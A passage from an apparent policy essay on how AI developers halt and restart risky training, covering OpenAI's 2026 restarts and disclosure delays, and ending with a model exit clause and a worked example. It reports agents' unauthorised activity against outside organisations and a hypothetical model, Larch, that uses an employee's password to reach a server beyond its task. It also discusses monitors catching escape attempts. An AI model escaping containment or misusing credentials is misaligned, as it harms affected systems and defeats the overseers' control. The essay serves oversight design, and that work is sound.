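- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning is sound for misuse by customers. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm than they used to. But the reasoning doesn't apply to a model that might break out of its developer's own systems, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's training run any safer. If each of two companies' training runs has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2 percent.

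For that reason, the clause should rarely help end a halt on training. The overall risk would rise, so OpenAI could not honestly satisfy the second condition. The last condition protects less than it might seem to, because a company could go from strong safeguards to ones only slightly better than the rival's.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. The public acknowledgement would show that it had, but the clause does not require OpenAI to make that acknowledgement before restarting.

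Both companies' provisions also depend on information that a developer may not have. In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI proposed in the essay that capability thresholds be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it promised to publish its own progress on that measure.

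If every developer measured perplexity on the same text in the same way, outsiders could check a claim that a rival had caught up, but they still couldn't tell whether the rival's safeguards were weaker. A developer should therefore treat a rival's release as a reason to review a halt sooner, and restart only if its own evidence is good enough.

### How late OpenAI disclosed its restarts

| Restart | Date of restart | Date of disclosure | Delay |
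|---|---|---|---|
| Limited internal use of the long-horizon model | Not published | 20 July 2026 | "Several weeks" |
| Large RL run | 28 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 4 days |
| Frontier RL training and internal use | 1 October 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 22 days |

The case in the first row is the least open of the three, although its delay may not have been the longest. OpenAI disclosed the pause and the restart in the same post, so the public learned of the problem with the model only after staff were using it again. For the large run, the public knew from 18 August that a restart was coming and roughly what OpenAI wanted to establish first.

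The Straits Times reported the October restart on 23 October, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced it publicly before then. The restart went undisclosed for twice as long as the 11-day halt had lasted. METR and Redwood Research published their summary of weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October. Anyone who read it that day and relied on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still stopped.

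OpenAI had a good reason to withhold some details. Its agents had found a flaw that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. The flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses, and publishing it before a fix was available would have put those systems at risk. But OpenAI could have published the date of the restart without mentioning Brotli.

Late disclosure prevents outsiders from objecting while an objection might still matter. OpenAI disclosed its August restart after four days and its October restart after 22. After 22 days, a training run may have changed the model a great deal, and a critic can only ask the developer to stop again. Late disclosure doesn't show that a decision was wrong, and OpenAI may have had better evidence for the October restart than for the August one.

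### The case for discretion

There are three good arguments against a developer trying to close all these routes by fixing its exit criteria in advance and applying them without exception.

Criteria set early may be wrong. Axios reports that most of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2023, well before the company's models approached the Critical level. Even much newer criteria could have missed the danger. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. An exit condition written that spring would probably have required good monitoring in those two places, but the attack came from an evaluation.

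Developers can also game fixed criteria. Suppose a model may restart if it tries to bypass a safeguard fewer than 10 times per 1,000 test tasks, and it tries 15 times in the first 1,000. The team then adds 1,000 easy tasks that give the model no reason to bypass a safeguard. The rate falls to 7.5 per 1,000, and the model passes without having changed. The person deciding on the restart can reject that result only if they have the discretion to consider more than the rate.

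Finally, a rigid rule may keep harmless work stopped. A condition that requires reliable monitoring of internet use makes no sense for a run with no internet connection. If OpenAI had been unable to resume any work until every environment met its new standard, its safety research would have had to wait instead of moving to the secure environments first.

These are reasons to let someone depart from the criteria, but not to leave the departure unrecorded. Britain has had a similar arrangement since the 1990s, under which listed companies follow a governance code or explain publicly why they have not. Such explanations can become routine phrases from which investors learn little, so a restart rule should also require an outside reviewer to comment on each explanation for departing from the criteria.

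### Weighing the remedies

Publishing criteria before a halt is the best protection against defining "adequate" afterwards, because the people writing the criteria don't yet know which result they need. The main drawback is that engineers may train the model or tune the safeguards to pass a known test. A developer can avoid most of this by publishing the pass mark and the type of test while keeping the tasks secret.

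The developer can also prove that it did not change the tasks. It publishes a hash of the task file on the day it finalises them, and an outside reviewer can later check that the file still matches. A match shows only that the test is the original one, so the reviewer still has to judge whether it was a good test.

**Keeping the halt in force by default.** Under this rule, work stays stopped until a named person approves its restart, however much time has passed. The rule helps prevent halted runs from resuming piece by piece or under new names, provided the developer has clearly defined the halted work. Its weakness is that a small project could stay stopped for months because nobody has time to review it. A fixed review date helps, as long as missing the date doesn't end the halt.

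A developer that adopts only one of these remedies should choose this one. Without it, a restart may involve no identifiable decision, which leaves the developer with no decision to explain or announce.

Writing down the reasons for a restart takes little work, since whoever approves a large run should already know them. Written reasons are useful if they cover each criterion and report failures as well as passes. A statement that "the new safeguards are in place" could be true of almost any restart. Written reasons also make reclassification easier to spot, because the decider has to say whether the evidence or the definition has changed.

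**Notice before a restart.** Outsiders can object to a restart in time only if the developer gives advance notice. Many have a direct interest. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. If a five-day notice period had begun only after all the other work was complete, it would have lengthened an 11-day halt by almost half. A developer can shorten the delay by giving notice while it finishes the paperwork, but it should complete the tests first so that it has results to announce.

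During a halt, a developer should be free to make its restart criteria stricter at once, because it may discover halfway through that they miss an important danger. Looser criteria should apply only to later halts. If one criterion plainly doesn't fit the case, the board's safety committee can waive it for that restart, without changing the rule itself, and publish the reason.

Employees can see a restart that their company conceals from outsiders. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

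The protection has gaps that matter for restarts. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary research engineer who notices that a supposedly halted run is in progress may not be protected. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. A report that OpenAI broke its halt clause may not qualify either, because the clause isn't part of the framework published under the Act. A developer can fill these gaps in its own policy by protecting all staff and contractors and letting them speak to the outside reviewer.

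### A model exit clause

A developer could adopt the following text, with its own figures in the schedule:

1. Within one working day of a halt, the company records which models, checkpoints, derived models and activities have stopped, and which safety work may continue. Halted work stays stopped, under any name, until the decider approves its restart in writing, except under clause 5.
2. The decider may approve a restart only if the safeguards are in place, the version that will run has passed the tests in the schedule, and a safety case puts the remaining risk at or below the limit in the schedule.
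3. The company publishes the schedule before any halt. The schedule contains the types of test, pass marks, risk limits and deciders. The company may keep test tasks secret if it gives them to the outside reviewer. For a danger that the schedule does not cover, the company publishes extra criteria before it runs the tests.
4. No date, silence, change of risk level or partial restart ends a halt. Every 30 days the decider reviews the halt and publishes what remains stopped.
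5. The head of safety may allow small offline steps without full approval, within a stated limit on their total computing power. The next review lists them.
6. The company logs every test attempt. The reviewer gives a written opinion, and a negative opinion delays the restart by 14 days.
7. At least five days before a restart under clause 2, the company publishes the scope, the result for each criterion, the reviewer's verdict, the decider's role and the reasons. It may withhold details that would help an attacker.
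8. During a halt, the company may tighten the schedule but not loosen it. The board's safety committee may waive a test that does not fit the case, after hearing the reviewer, but may not waive the risk limit. The notice explains any waiver.
9. A rival's progress may justify an earlier review, but not a restart or a waiver.
10. Approval lapses if the model, safeguards or environment changes beyond what the reviewer examined. Anyone on duty may stop the work.
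11. Any employee or contractor may report a suspected breach to the board committee, the reviewer or a public authority. The company may not penalise them for it.

Suppose a developer has adopted this clause. For large RL runs, its schedule requires 600 independent trials without a successful escape, which gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 0.5 percent on the escape rate. The monitor must also catch at least 190 of 200 unseen replays within 15 minutes.

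On 2 March a model called Larch uses an employee's password to reach a server unrelated to its task, and the engineer on duty stops the run. The next day the company lists Larch, its 14 checkpoints and two models trained from it as halted, but lets offline containment tests continue.

On 12 March the repaired monitor catches 181 of 200 replays and fails. A manager points out that 11 of the 19 misses did no damage, and that counting them as passes would raise the total to 192. Clause 8 forbids this because it would loosen the pass mark during the halt. On 16 March a rival releases a comparable model. The chief executive asks for an early review and gets one, but Larch stays stopped because the monitor has not yet passed. The team improves the monitor, which catches 194 of 200 new replays on 20 March. Both results go into the log.

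One test in the schedule measures how a model behaves with live web access, which the new run will not have. The board's safety committee waives the test after the reviewer agrees. The reviewer notices that the escape trials used version 7 of the training environment, but the run will use version 8. The team repeats all 600 trials on version 8 without a successful escape, and the remaining risk estimated in the safety case is below the limit.

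On 26 March the company publishes its notice, which includes the failed monitor test and the waiver, and on 31 March it restarts the run. On 9 April an engineer connects a new logging service to the environment. Nobody has tested the service as an escape route, so the approval lapses and the engineer on duty stops the run again.
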